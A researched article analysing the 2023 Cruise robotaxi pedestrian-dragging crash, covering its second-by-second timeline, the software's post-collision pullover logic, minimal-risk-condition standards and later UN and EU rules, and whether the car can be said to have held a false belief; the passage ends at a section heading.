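# The 2023 Cruise robotaxi pedestrian dragging: a safety maneuver carried out on a false belief

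## What happened on October 2, 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan Sentra hit a pedestrian near the corner of Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in the path of a driverless taxi belonging to the company Cruise. The taxi struck her with its front bumper, rolled over her with its left front wheel and stopped. Its software had wrongly registered a collision on the side of the car, and the programmed response to that was to pull over instead of staying put. A twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi moved off with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet before it stopped again. She survived with severe injuries.

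### The company and the car

General Motors bought Cruise in 2016, three years after it was founded in San Francisco. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid passenger transport in the state, Cruise (2024) said it opened a driverless ride service in the city in September 2021 and began charging for rides in June 2022. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) describes dozens of complaints from emergency crews about robotaxis in their way, and a crash on August 17, 2023, in which a Cruise car failed to yield to a fire truck with its lights and siren on. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, responded by capping the number of Cruise cars on the road.

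The car in the crash was a small electric hatchback based on the Chevrolet Bolt, with about 5,000 miles on the odometer and a label on the back naming it "Panini". It had no driver or passengers. Remote assistance staff in Arizona could see its video and advise it when it sent a request, but they did not steer it or monitor it continuously. That morning, technicians had cleaned its sensors and run calibration tests because the car had flagged its right front camera. Investigators later found no sign that a sensor, computer or mechanical part had failed, so the explanation must lie in how the system behaved while working.

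The automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive the car without a human driver. Cruise's system worked in a sequence of stages, and how it processed data about the pedestrian shows what each stage did.

The car sensed its surroundings with cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures the distance to surfaces by timing the reflections of its laser pulses. Lidar works in the dark and measures distance well, but it detects only surfaces in its line of sight, so it misses anything hidden behind another object or the car's own bodywork.

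Next, the perception software turned those measurements into a list of objects. For each one it stored a class (car, pedestrian and so on) and an object track, a running estimate of the object's position and motion. One of the lidars detected the pedestrian 38.3 seconds before the taxi hit her, while she was still on the sidewalk north of Market Street. The software classified her as a pedestrian and assigned her track number 138048784. A track lasts only as long as new measurements keep matching it. The system could also register that a patch of road was occupied without identifying what was there, a cruder signal that mattered in this crash.

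Cruise's prediction system used a deep-learning model to compute where each object would probably go, based on the tracks and the surrounding scene. The planning system then picked a path and speed that kept the car clear of those predicted paths. Both systems used a semantic map, a stored map that labels lanes, lane edges and permitted stopping places. Two other systems acted only when something had gone wrong. A collision detection system registered an impact, estimated its location and severity, and chose the response. A set of monitors could put the car into a degraded state, a mode with a set response for each level of fault the car detected in itself.

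### Who wrote the account

Nearly everything the public knows about the seconds around the crash comes from two reports in that filing. The law firm Quinn Emanuel Urquhart & Sullivan wrote the first, dated January 24, 2024, for Cruise, Cruise's holding company and General Motors Holdings jointly. The lawyers examined what Cruise had told regulators, because the company had been slow to disclose the dragging. They reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. They treated the safety of Cruise's cars as outside their mandate.

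Exponent, an engineering consultancy in Menlo Park, California, wrote the second report, a root cause analysis dated December 12, 2023, which the law firm attached as an appendix. Cruise had hired both firms. Exponent's engineers inspected the car, questioned Cruise's engineers and stepped through the recorded data frame by frame in a viewing tool built by Cruise. Exponent warns that it could not guarantee the accuracy or completeness of what Cruise supplied, that it lacked the time to evaluate every relevant aspect of the software, and that Cruise's overall safety systems, culture and technology were outside its scope. Neither the law firm's report, which deals with Cruise's candor, nor Exponent's, which deals with how the dragging happened, settles whether Cruise had good grounds to put this car on this street without a driver.

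Cruise then redacted much of Exponent's text as confidential business information. The legal scholar Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that Cruise redacted even the number of exterior camera views, and describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants. Cruise also redacted two entire sections of the analysis, including their headings. Their place in the outline suggests that they covered how the driving system interpreted the contact with the pedestrian and what followed, which is the part an outside reader would most want to see.

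Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, assembled the scattered figures into one sequence. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible, but in the shorter *Lessons* paper he judges the basic facts accurate enough to learn from. He had no outside funding or outside data for the work. His disagreements with Exponent are mostly about how to interpret the same numbers.

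The basic outline of events no longer depends only on Cruise's consultants. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* gives the version Cruise accepted in a 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors: the car ran over the woman, stopped, did not detect her underneath, and dragged her "over 20 feet" while trying to pull over.

### The sequence, second by second

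Exponent measured time from the moment the taxi's front bumper touched the pedestrian, so earlier times are negative. The speed limit on the street was 25 mph.

| Time (seconds) | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | The system starts to track the pedestrian | slowing for a red light |
| −10 | The light turns green for the Cruise car and the Nissan | 0 |
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk on Fifth Street against the signal | 5.5 mph |
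| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She pauses in the Nissan's lane | 15.0 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The system drops her object track | about 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of the point of contact | 18.4 mph |
| −0.41 | The system's collision checker predicts an imminent collision | not published |
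| −0.25 | The car commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | braking |
| 1.78 | The car stops for the first time | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car starts to move again | rising, to 7.7 mph at most |
| 3.8 | Traction control reacts to a spinning wheel | moving |
| 5.8 | The car enters a degraded state and begins to stop | moving |
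| 8.8 | The car reaches its final position | 0 |

The two cars had been waiting side by side at the red light on the north side of Market Street, the taxi in the right lane and the Nissan to its left. The pedestrian had just crossed Market Street and stood at the far corner. When the light changed, both cars started across the intersection toward an empty crosswalk. About two seconds later, she stepped into it against a "Do Not Walk" signal, walking from the drivers' right to their left. She crossed the taxi's lane in 2.6 seconds, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. The video shows her waving or signaling, possibly at the oncoming cars. She does not appear to have looked left, toward the Nissan.

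The Nissan hit her without braking. She stayed on the car for about 1.7 seconds, first on the hood and then tumbling up to the roof, while it veered left across the center line and then back to the right. Exponent is inconsistent about when the Nissan's driver braked. Its summary puts the brake lights a tenth of a second after the impact, while its detailed reconstruction puts them a tenth of a second after she came off the car, nearly two seconds later. Koopman's timeline uses the later moment, which the detailed reconstruction ties to particular video frames. The rightward swerve and the braking sent her into the next lane, where she landed face down in front of the taxi, which was then about one car length behind the Nissan.

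In the last half second before contact, the taxi's software detected the pedestrian only intermittently. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before contact. A cruder signal, the detection of occupied space ahead, triggered the brakes, but by then the taxi had time to slow by only half a mile per hour.

According to an interviewer's notes that Quinn Emanuel obtained, a remote assistance operator in Arizona described seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood" of the taxi. Koopman accepts this account and concludes that she was at least partly on the hood before she went under. Exponent instead concluded from the recorded frames that she lay in the lane for most of a second, with one leg bent upward, before the bumper struck her there. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers tried to speak to the operators, but one declined and the other did not reply. The operator's remark is secondhand, which makes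 it weak evidence against a frame-by-frame reconstruction, although some pages of that reconstruction are blacked out.

After contact, the brakes took full effect. Exponent estimates that the car decelerated at an average of 0.44 times the acceleration of gravity, which would have stopped it in roughly 25 feet. The 20 feet of dragging cited in every account of the crash began only after this first stop. The car stood still for about 0.05 seconds, too briefly for anyone in Arizona to have intervened remotely, and then drove forward. It might have continued for up to 100 feet, but the pedestrian's body slowed one of the wheels, and the difference in wheel speeds led the software to diagnose a fault and stop the car. Its left rear tire came to rest on her legs.

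### The Nissan's driver

San Francisco police completed their collision report on October 6. Based on statements, video and physical evidence, they concluded that the driver of the Nissan was "most at fault". They cited the driver for failing to yield to a pedestrian and for leaving the scene of an injury crash, and they also cited the pedestrian. In May 2024, Mathews reported in *GM-owned Cruise reached a more than $8M settlement with pedestrian* that the police were still investigating. Koopman wrote around the same time that nobody had caught the driver.

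Quinn Emanuel's report ends by stating that the accident would never have happened without the hit-and-run driver. Koopman calls this "narrowly true", which seems right, since without the Nissan the woman would not have been lying in the taxi's lane. But the Nissan's driver did not make the taxi move again after it had stopped, and a company that runs cars in city traffic has to expect other people to drive badly. The finding on fault settles who caused the first impact but leaves open how well the taxi handled what came next, starting with whether it could have avoided hitting her.

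### Could the taxi have missed her?

In its statement releasing the two reports, Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". Its own consultants at Exponent were more cautious. They wrote that the collision "may not have been avoidable", even if the system had reacted to the Nissan's impact, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. In the first public statements, the authorities said the driverless car did not stop fast enough, according to CBS News' *Hit-and-run driver strikes pedestrian, who is then run over by robotaxi*.

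Exponent compared the time a human driver would have needed to stop with the time available. At night, drivers need about 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard and 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to one they expect. Braking to a halt from the taxi's speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. Even the fastest response to an unexpected hazard, followed by the fastest stop, would therefore take 3.1 seconds, and the taxi reached the pedestrian 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. A driver who reacted only when she came off the Nissan, or when she landed, could not have stopped in time. Some drivers would also have missed the first impact because of glare or because the car's windshield pillar hid it.

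Adding the two times and comparing the total with the 2.9 seconds slightly underestimates the human driver, because a braking car covers less ground than one that keeps its speed. Exponent calculates elsewhere in the same report that, allowing for the lag in the brakes, a braking command at least 0.78 seconds before contact would have stopped the taxi short of her. A driver who saw the Nissan hit her and responded in 2.0 seconds would have been braking 0.9 seconds before contact, just in time. A driver who took longer than about 2.1 seconds would have hit her, though at a lower speed. So "probably" is still justified, but by a smaller margin than Exponent's text suggests.

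The same figure counts against Cruise when the driver is a computer. At 0.78 seconds before contact, the pedestrian had just landed and the taxi was 21.5 feet away, traveling at 18.4 mph. A firm paid by Cruise published that number against its client's interest, which makes it some of the more trustworthy material in the filing. Koopman concludes that physics did not rule out a stop. The car's software took 0.53 seconds from her landing to issue the braking command.

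To avoid her entirely from that point, the car would have had to react with no delay, which no real system does. Koopman concedes that some delay may be unavoidable and notes that tuning a car to brake sooner also makes it brake more for obstacles that are not there. Dan Luu, a software engineer who published detailed notes on the filing, found the half-second delay surprising, but a former industry executive whom Luu consulted did not. Exponent agrees that braking somewhat earlier could have made the impact less severe, but did not calculate by how much. The zero-delay stop is best treated as the limit of what was possible, and is too strict a standard for blaming the software.

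Koopman has a better argument, which concerns the taxi's acceleration several seconds earlier. While the pedestrian was walking across the taxi's lane, the taxi sped up from 5.5 to about 13.5 mph because its prediction model had computed that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. She did clear the lane, but the taxi still had the extra speed when she landed back in the lane. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that if the taxi had held 13.5 mph from the moment she left its lane, it would have been some 20 feet farther back when she landed, with about twice as much road to stop in and much less speed to lose. Even with its half-second delay, it should have stopped in time.

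It is less clear whether the acceleration was also unlawful. Koopman cites the section of the California Vehicle Code under which a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk "shall reduce the speed of the vehicle" and, in one of the two papers, treats this as a flat requirement. But the same sentence of the code allows "any other action" necessary for the pedestrian's safety as an alternative, and in the longer paper Koopman calls the acceleration inconsistent with the rule in one place and a potential violation in another. The taxi had a green light and the pedestrian was crossing against hers. Many human drivers would have accelerated too, and the Nissan's driver did. It was still poor defensive driving, because a pedestrian whose way is blocked in the middle of a busy street may well turn back.

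The Cruise car had a second chance to slow down during the 1.8 seconds the pedestrian stood in the Nissan's lane. Its system had computed paths for her and for the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either path would cross its own. Exponent lists this lack of anticipation as a contributing factor. DMV officials raised the idea that the car should have foreseen such a crash at a meeting on October 3, and afterward a Cruise employee called it an "insane hypothetical" in a chat message, according to Luu's notes. Koopman replies that cars do hit pedestrians and throw them into other lanes, and that a designer can foresee the danger without being able to compute where the person will land. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a similar crash in Dallas in August 2026, in which the second vehicle was a Waymo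 robotaxi in the opposite lane. One more case does not show that such crashes are common, but it does weaken the claim that the scenario was far-fetched.

On the evidence, most human drivers in the taxi's position and at its speed would have hit her. But saying the taxi hit her "unavoidably" is too strong, because a car that had slowed for a pedestrian in the crosswalk, or for one stranded in the next lane, would very likely have missed her or hit her gently.

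### Her injuries and recovery

A bystander called 911 about two minutes after the crash. Firefighters found the woman pinned under the car with what their department called "multiple traumatic injuries". *Woman injured after being struck by SF hit-and-run driver* (Howland, Johns and Phan, 2023) reports that the crew freed her with the "jaws of life", a powered rescue tool. She arrived by ambulance at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital in critical condition, according to Mathews. She stayed there for months, Mission Local (2024) reported, and the hospital had discharged her by May 2024 but would not say more. Her identity has never become public, and her condition after discharge is unknown.

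The public record does not show precisely how much of the pedestrian's injury came from the dragging. In its order, the DMV said the pullover maneuver "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". Koopman goes further, writing that it "undoubtedly" made her injuries much worse. A contractor whom Cruise sent to the scene photographed a trail of blood along the taxi's path and saw pieces of skin two to three car lengths behind where it stopped. That fits Koopman's view, as does common sense. But the hospital has released nothing that would separate the injuries caused by the Nissan, the taxi's front wheel and the 20 feet of dragging.

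## Pulling over as a way to reduce risk

The maneuver that dragged the woman was a safety feature. Cruise had programmed its cars to leave the traffic lane after many kinds of collision, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state this maneuver is meant to reach. Reaching it does not guarantee that the risk is minimal, and the definition fits a broken-down car much better than a car that has just run someone over.

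### What a minimal risk condition is

The usual starting point is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known to engineers as J3016. SAE International is an engineering association that writes technical standards for the vehicle industry. J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A driverless taxi that works only within one city is Level 4. J3016 defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state to which a person or an automated driving system may bring a vehicle "to reduce the risk of a crash" when a trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 4 system must be able to reach that state without human help.

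The definition of a minimal risk condition doesn't specify where the car must stop. According to a note in J3016, the car may stop in its current path, leave the active lane, or drive back to the depot. It can reach a minimal risk condition through an emergency stop, in which it brakes and stays where it is, or through a pullover, in which it keeps driving for a while first. The result of a pullover therefore depends on whether the system has correctly worked out what is around and under the car.

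J3016 also ties the condition to fallback, the response to either a failure that prevents the system from driving reliably or the car's departure from the conditions it was designed for. A collision is neither of these, since a car can run somebody over with every part in working order, as Cruise's did. The phrase "cannot or should not" is broad enough to include a collision, and Cruise used the concept that way, but both examples under SAE's definition concern malfunctions, one of them a failed power supply. The obvious danger for a car with a failed power supply is that other traffic will hit it, and there is no particular reason to expect a person underneath it. J3016 has a separate term, the failure mitigation strategy, for breakdowns so bad that the driving system can no longer control the car at all and other parts of the vehicle bring it to a controlled stop in its path.

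A minimal risk condition also doesn't have to be the least risky thing the car could do. Koopman notes in a footnote that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the remaining risk "need not be objectively 'minimal'". J3016 defines vocabulary and is not intended to set requirements. To find the least risky act, a designer would have to compare everything the car could do, including nothing, based on who is nearby and what would happen to them. A car can satisfy SAE's definition without anyone having made that comparison.

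Read literally, the definition covers only the risk of a future crash, not further injury to a woman already under the car. Driving to the curb with her there might well meet the definition by lowering the chance of another vehicle hitting the taxi. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, has a broader aim of reducing the risk of "a collision or other loss", which surely includes further injury to someone the car has already struck.

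Before the crash, at least one critic thought J3016 was too lenient toward cars that stop in the road. In a piece published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), the critic argued that if the minimal risk condition is whatever state a given system can manage, every system always achieves it. The critic proposed splitting the term into an "attainable" condition, which is the best the driving system can do given its own limitations, and an "expected" condition, which is what the vehicle should reach given its other parts and its surroundings, regardless of weaknesses in the driving system. If a deer smashes a car's sensors and the system can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, stopping in the lane may be the best attainable condition. The expected condition is still to reach the shoulder, so the system has failed even though stopping was sensible.

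Under that proposal, a car that ends its trip early should normally stop outside the active lane unless its surroundings or some other part of the vehicle prevent it. In the San Francisco case, the car should have stayed where it was under this exception, because a person was trapped underneath. But a car's software can apply the exception only if it has detected that the person is there.

### How Cruise's software chose between stopping and moving

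A month after the crash, Cruise filed a recall notice with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a system designed to perform a maneuver after a collision "to minimize safety risks and other disruption to the extent possible". In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stop and stay where it was. Exponent's analysis, in Cruise's filing with the state utilities commission, explains how the software chose between the two.

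The collision detection system drew on several streams of data and registered a potential collision when they exceeded a threshold. Exponent calls this threshold dynamic because it took the various streams into account.

The system then sorted the struck object into one of two classes. The first covered motor vehicles and other large objects. The second covered vulnerable road users (people on the road who are not inside a vehicle), small objects, and anything the software had not classified. As a precaution, the car responded to hitting an unidentified object as though it had hit a person. Exponent concludes that the software's intermittent recognition of the woman as a pedestrian therefore made no difference to what the car did after hitting her.

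The system next determined whether the impact was on the front, rear, left side or right side. It used the object tracks from just before the collision, so the result could be no more accurate than the last stored estimate of where the object was.

The object's class and the side struck helped determine a collision's severity level, which ranked how likely the collision was to injure someone. Lower numbers meant a greater risk of injury. The level also depended on other variables, whose names Cruise blacked out.

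Finally, the software selected a stopping maneuver for the type of collision it had registered. A frontal collision with a vulnerable road user called for an emergency stop. On October 2, the software wrongly registered a side collision, so it selected the milder pullover maneuver, which Exponent calls an outermost lane stop. To complete this maneuver, the car had to be in the outermost lane and at a place where the system accepted stopping. The system relied on the semantic map to judge this.

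Cruise redacted all three tables and their titles in this part of Exponent's report, so the public has no full list of which collisions led to which response. The strongest evidence is the pair of outcomes Exponent gives for October 2. The person and the collision were the same in both, and only the recorded location of the impact differed.

Nothing in the published description requires the car to locate the struck person or get anyone's approval before it moves. The software made a cautious assumption about what the car had hit, but took no comparable precaution about where that person had ended up. Koopman writes that letting a car decide by itself to move after hitting a presumed vulnerable road user "seems a poor system-level safety approach", and that at the very least the position of every such person, including anyone who might be under the car, should be unambiguous first. This objection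 holds even if one accepts the rest of Cruise's design.

### The five degraded states

Cruise had a separate scale of five degraded states for problems with the car itself. It defined these by the presence of "latched failures", meaning faults that stay registered once the system has detected them, and ranked the states by how much driving ability the car had left.

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
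|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault that needs servicing | Works normally for the rest of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Completes its current trip, under tighter limits if necessary, then returns to the depot for repair |
| 3 | A malfunction that degrades performance and threatens the ability to drive | Pulls over to a safe place at the roadside, parks and turns on its hazard lights |
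| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving function, with a backup taking over | Slows gradually to a stop while steering out of high-risk areas such as intersections, then parks with hazard lights on |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving function | Stops quickly in its lane and parks with hazard lights on |

A higher number means less remaining ability, the reverse of the collision scale. Getting to the roadside requires driving, so a car that can still drive well goes there, while one that has lost its main driving function stops where it is. In states 3 to 5, a field crew has to retrieve the car.

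Cruise's engineers had already accepted that a car should move less when it is less able to move safely. But they measured that ability by the condition of the equipment, so their scale did not account for a car whose sensors and computers all worked but whose stored picture of its surroundings was wrong. The taxi was not in a degraded state just before the collision, and it later entered one in response to its wheels, not to the woman underneath. Koopman classes such problems as functional insufficiencies, an engineering term for cases in which a system works as built but is not good enough for the situation.

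### Three collisions

It helps to run the collision rule on some simpler cases than the one in San Francisco.

Suppose a Cruise car is traveling in the middle lane of a fast road when a driver alongside drifts over and scrapes its door. The software registers a motor vehicle, a side impact and a low risk of injury. The published description implies that the car would then pull over, which is the right response because stopping in the lane would create a serious danger of being hit from behind. At 45 mph, a car covers 66 feet every second. Exponent allows two to three seconds for a surprised driver to react at night, so the next car would travel between 130 and 200 feet before its driver even touched the brakes. Stopping in the lane would also prevent almost no harm, since the people in the other car are inside their vehicle and nobody is lying in the road.

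If the car hits a pedestrian head-on, the software registers a vulnerable road user and a frontal impact, and selects an emergency stop. This also seems right. The person is probably on the ground just ahead of the car or partly beneath it, where any forward movement could severely injure them. The stopped car may block a lane and could still be hit from behind, but on a city street at moderate speed that is a much smaller concern, and an injured person in the road would block the lane anyway.

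A cyclist who loses balance and falls against the right side of the car is a harder case. The software registers a vulnerable road user and a side impact, as it did on October 2, but this time the side impact is real. If it responds the same way, the car pulls over, which in the United States means moving right, toward the cyclist.

Pulling over would not necessarily cause harm. The planning system steers around objects it is still tracking, so a cyclist lying in plain view a few feet away would probably be safe. Some of the blacked-out variables might also have raised the severity rating of a hard blow enough to trigger an emergency stop. But the car blocks its own lidar's view of a person lying against the bodywork or between the wheels, and the planner cannot steer around someone the system is no longer tracking.

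The rule used the side of the impact to infer where the struck person would be afterward. That works fairly well for another car, which is large and easy to keep tracking, but a human body can fall, roll or slide under the taxi after contact. If the taxi had correctly registered a frontal impact on October 2, it would have stayed still, but registering the impact correctly would not help the cyclist.

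### Why pulling over was attractive

The scraped door shows why pulling over is appealing, and it is more appealing when the car has no driver. An empty robotaxi has nobody inside to wave traffic around it or push it to the side. If it stops in a lane and its software does not move it, it stays there until a crew arrives.

By the summer of 2023, robotaxis blocking traffic had become a public dispute in San Francisco. Emergency crews had made dozens of complaints, and the cars were also causing congestion. Koopman describes the hearings before the utilities commission as "particularly contentious" and cites a *Los Angeles Times* story of August 12, 2023, about a long line of Cruise robotaxis that stopped and clogged streets in the North Beach neighborhood. The collision with the fire truck, which injured the robotaxi's passenger, came a week after the commission's most recent approval. Cruise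 therefore had strong reasons to want its cars out of the road.

Koopman suggests that such criticism may have led Cruise to let its cars move by themselves after a collision, but presents this as speculation, without supporting documents. In the recall notice, Cruise gave October 26, 2021, as the start of production for the affected collision detection software, well over a year before the quarrels of 2023. If the software included the pullover response from the beginning, those quarrels cannot be the reason Cruise built that response. They could still have made the company reluctant to have its cars stay put more often.

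The pressure to keep robotaxis from blocking the road was also reasonable. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine can lead to a death that will not appear in the robotaxi's collision record. Cruise's stated aim of minimizing "safety risks and other disruption" includes both safety and disruption but does not rank them.

### What standards and law require in late 2026

Three years after the crash, the published standards still offer little direct guidance on whether a car should move after hitting someone. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) lists its counterpart to SAE's vocabulary, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as due for revision. A separate ISO standard (2024) covers the maneuvers by which a car reaches a minimal risk condition and how to test them. SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving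 System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025), released near the end of 2025 by an affiliated industry safety consortium, classifies the ways a driverless vehicle can be stopped. Its shared terms make such stops easier to discuss, but a company can use them correctly and still program its cars to move when they should not.

#### The United Nations regulation

The biggest legal change came on June 24, 2026, when a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation, listed as UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), covers passenger and goods vehicles, among others. It requires manufacturers to show through a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, that their systems pose no unreasonable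 risk. Manufacturers must also run audited safety management systems, meet standards for the credibility of their tests, and monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026).

In late April and early May 2026, the drafters also worked on a revision that replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one of the annexes with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to the drafting record at GlobalAutoRegs. "Mitigated" is a better word because it means that the risk is lower than it would otherwise have been, and readers are unlikely to mistake it for a promise that no safer option existed.

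The new name does not specify where a car should stop. A proposed passage in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the companion text to the regulation, notes that the requirements establish when a vehicle must reach the condition, but not how it should get there or what the end state should be. The vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. Acceptable examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway, or driving to the nearest parking spot.

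Paragraph 6.1.3.3.2 of the regulation covers behavior after a collision. The drafters' proposed guidance, also on GlobalAutoRegs, describes an exception for cases in which the vehicle needs to move before anyone can verify the operational state of its driving system. This implies that the vehicle should ordinarily not move until that state has been verified. Such a rule is a step toward what critics of Cruise wanted, but it calls for a check of the driving system's condition. Nothing in the Cruise taxi had broken, so that check might well have cleared it to move.

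Reporting rules have a similar gap. Manufacturers must report when a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition that it needed to reach. SAE International's *ADS* (2026), which proposes wording for that duty, states in its rationale that the duty does not require a report when a vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe place, or when conflicts occur on the way. On this reading, a car that dragged someone to the curb and parked there would have reached the condition successfully, and this duty would not require a report. Other reporting duties might still cover such an event, since a monitoring system should detect a collision that causes serious injury.

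The guidance is still a draft. According to the meeting record at GlobalAutoRegs, the responsible working party planned to review it in September 2026, and the parent forum was to discuss it in November and was expected to vote the following March. Until then, manufacturers have no agreed interpretation of the regulation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft of a parallel UN global technical regulation as setting no quantitative performance requirements and mandating no particular technology, so it doesn't give manufacturers a numerical standard to use instead.

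The California DMV's suspension order of October 2023 treated the pullover as having increased the danger. The order puts other companies on notice that calling a movement a safety maneuver will not protect them, but it applies to one crash and does not set a general rule for what a car must do after a collision.

#### The European Union's rules

European law is more explicit about what must happen after an accident. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. After a traffic accident, the system must aim to stop the vehicle and to perform a minimal risk maneuver that ends in "the safest possible place taking into account surrounding traffic and road infrastructure". The vehicle may not resume normal operation until a self-check or an on-board or remote operator has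 confirmed that it is in a safe operational state.

These provisions alone probably would not have kept the Cruise taxi still. The taxi did stop, but it then started moving toward what its software treated as a better stopping place, so it had not resumed normal operation. A self-check looks for faults in the car, and the wording about the safest place mentions traffic and infrastructure but not people on the ground.

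Other parts of the regulation would give an approval authority better grounds to object. The system must "give the highest priority to the protection of human life", whereas its duty to avoid disrupting traffic applies only in an "appropriate safety oriented way". This ranks safety above traffic flow more clearly than Cruise's phrase about risks and disruption does. The Commission also requires manufacturers to address hazards that arise without any fault, such as false and missed detections. An authority could reasonably argue that a car does not meet these requirements if it drives off after losing track of a pedestrian it has struck. But the authority would have to rely on these general duties, because the regulation does not explicitly require a car to stay still when someone may be underneath it.

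Once a vehicle has stopped in a minimal risk maneuver, the Commission allows an operator, on board or remote, to request that it move to a preferable place nearby at up to 6 km/h (3.7 mph). The Cruise taxi reached twice that speed during its pullover, and no human had requested the movement.

In March 2026 the European Commission amended these rules, mainly to allow automated valet parking on a larger scale, and left the provision on accidents unchanged. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds a requirement for parking systems that comes close to what was missing in San Francisco. In one approval test, an examiner takes an object the size of the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and places it around the stationary vehicle. The system must not start the trip until the object is gone. The test applies to parking areas, at speeds of up to 30 km/h, and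 the phrase "around the vehicle" does not clearly include the space beneath it.

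## What the car had wrong

Cruise's software used stored data about the collision, nearby objects and the road to determine whether the car should stay put or pull over. On October 2, those data recorded a frontal impact as a side impact, mislabeled the edge of the lane and included no track of anyone underneath the car. The missing track needs a different repair from the two false records.

### Can a car have a false belief?

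Writers on the crash often describe the car in mental terms. Mathews (2024), in *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to cautionary tale*, describes the car as "unaware it was dragging a person", and Koopman writes that it "essentially forgot" having hit a pedestrian. A narrower term is "false belief", meaning a stored representation of the situation that is wrong and determines what the system does.

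The best-known argument for talking about machines this way is in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987), which describes a method of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent. An observer works out which beliefs the thing ought to have in its situation and which goals it has, then predicts that it will do whatever serves those goals if the beliefs are true. People do this all the time with chess programs. Dennett claims that if the method predicts a system's behavior reliably and in detail, the system really has beliefs, and there is no deeper fact about whether it does.

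The intentional stance partly works on the Cruise car. Someone who knew that the car was built to leave traffic after a side collision, and that it had just registered one, could predict the pullover without reading any code. But Dennett's observer starts from the beliefs a system *ought* to have, and a sensible agent that has just driven over someone ought to believe that the person may be underneath it, so the observer would expect the car to stay still. When a prediction fails like this, Dennett advises switching to what he calls the design stance and looking at how the system works inside, which is roughly what Exponent's engineers did. The intentional stance therefore supports using the word "belief", but it doesn't identify which false belief the car had.

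Functional accounts of belief are more useful here. They define a belief as a state that perception produces and that combines with aims to produce action. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in *General Propositions and Causality* (1929), called a belief "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". The Cruise car's record of the impact location played this role. The car derived the record from sensor data by way of its object tracks, and the record combined with a programmed aim of clearing the traffic lane to make the car move.

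The obvious objection is that calling the car's error a false belief is only a figure of speech. John Searle made a similar argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), against the computer scientist John McCarthy's remark that even thermostats have beliefs. Searle held that a machine's states are about something only because the people who build and use it interpret them that way. On that view, Cruise's engineers knew what "side impact" meant but the car did not, just as a fuel gauge does not believe that the tank is full.

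Stephen Stich raised a different worry in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978). Some states, such as the early stages of visual processing, guide a person's behavior but are cut off from nearly everything else the person knows. Stich argued that these are not beliefs. The Cruise car's record of the impact looks a lot like one of these states, since the published description shows it affecting little besides the severity estimate and the choice of maneuver. A human driver who thought she had clipped someone with the side of her car would also expect to find that person lying next to it, and would start to worry if she saw nobody there.

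Stich's objection is more useful because it identifies a real difference between this car and a driver. But explaining the dragging doesn't require settling either dispute. It is enough that the record represented something definite, that it could be wrong, and that a different record would have led to a different action. A fuel gauge can also be wrong, but the engine runs the same whatever the gauge shows, so a faulty gauge does not give a car a false belief in this sense. None of this implies that the car was conscious.

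Under the narrow definition, a word like "unaware" is also too imprecise, because it applies equally to a car that has stored the wrong position for a person and a car that has stored nothing about her. On October 2, the Cruise car went from one of these conditions to the other within about two seconds.

### A frontal impact recorded as a side impact

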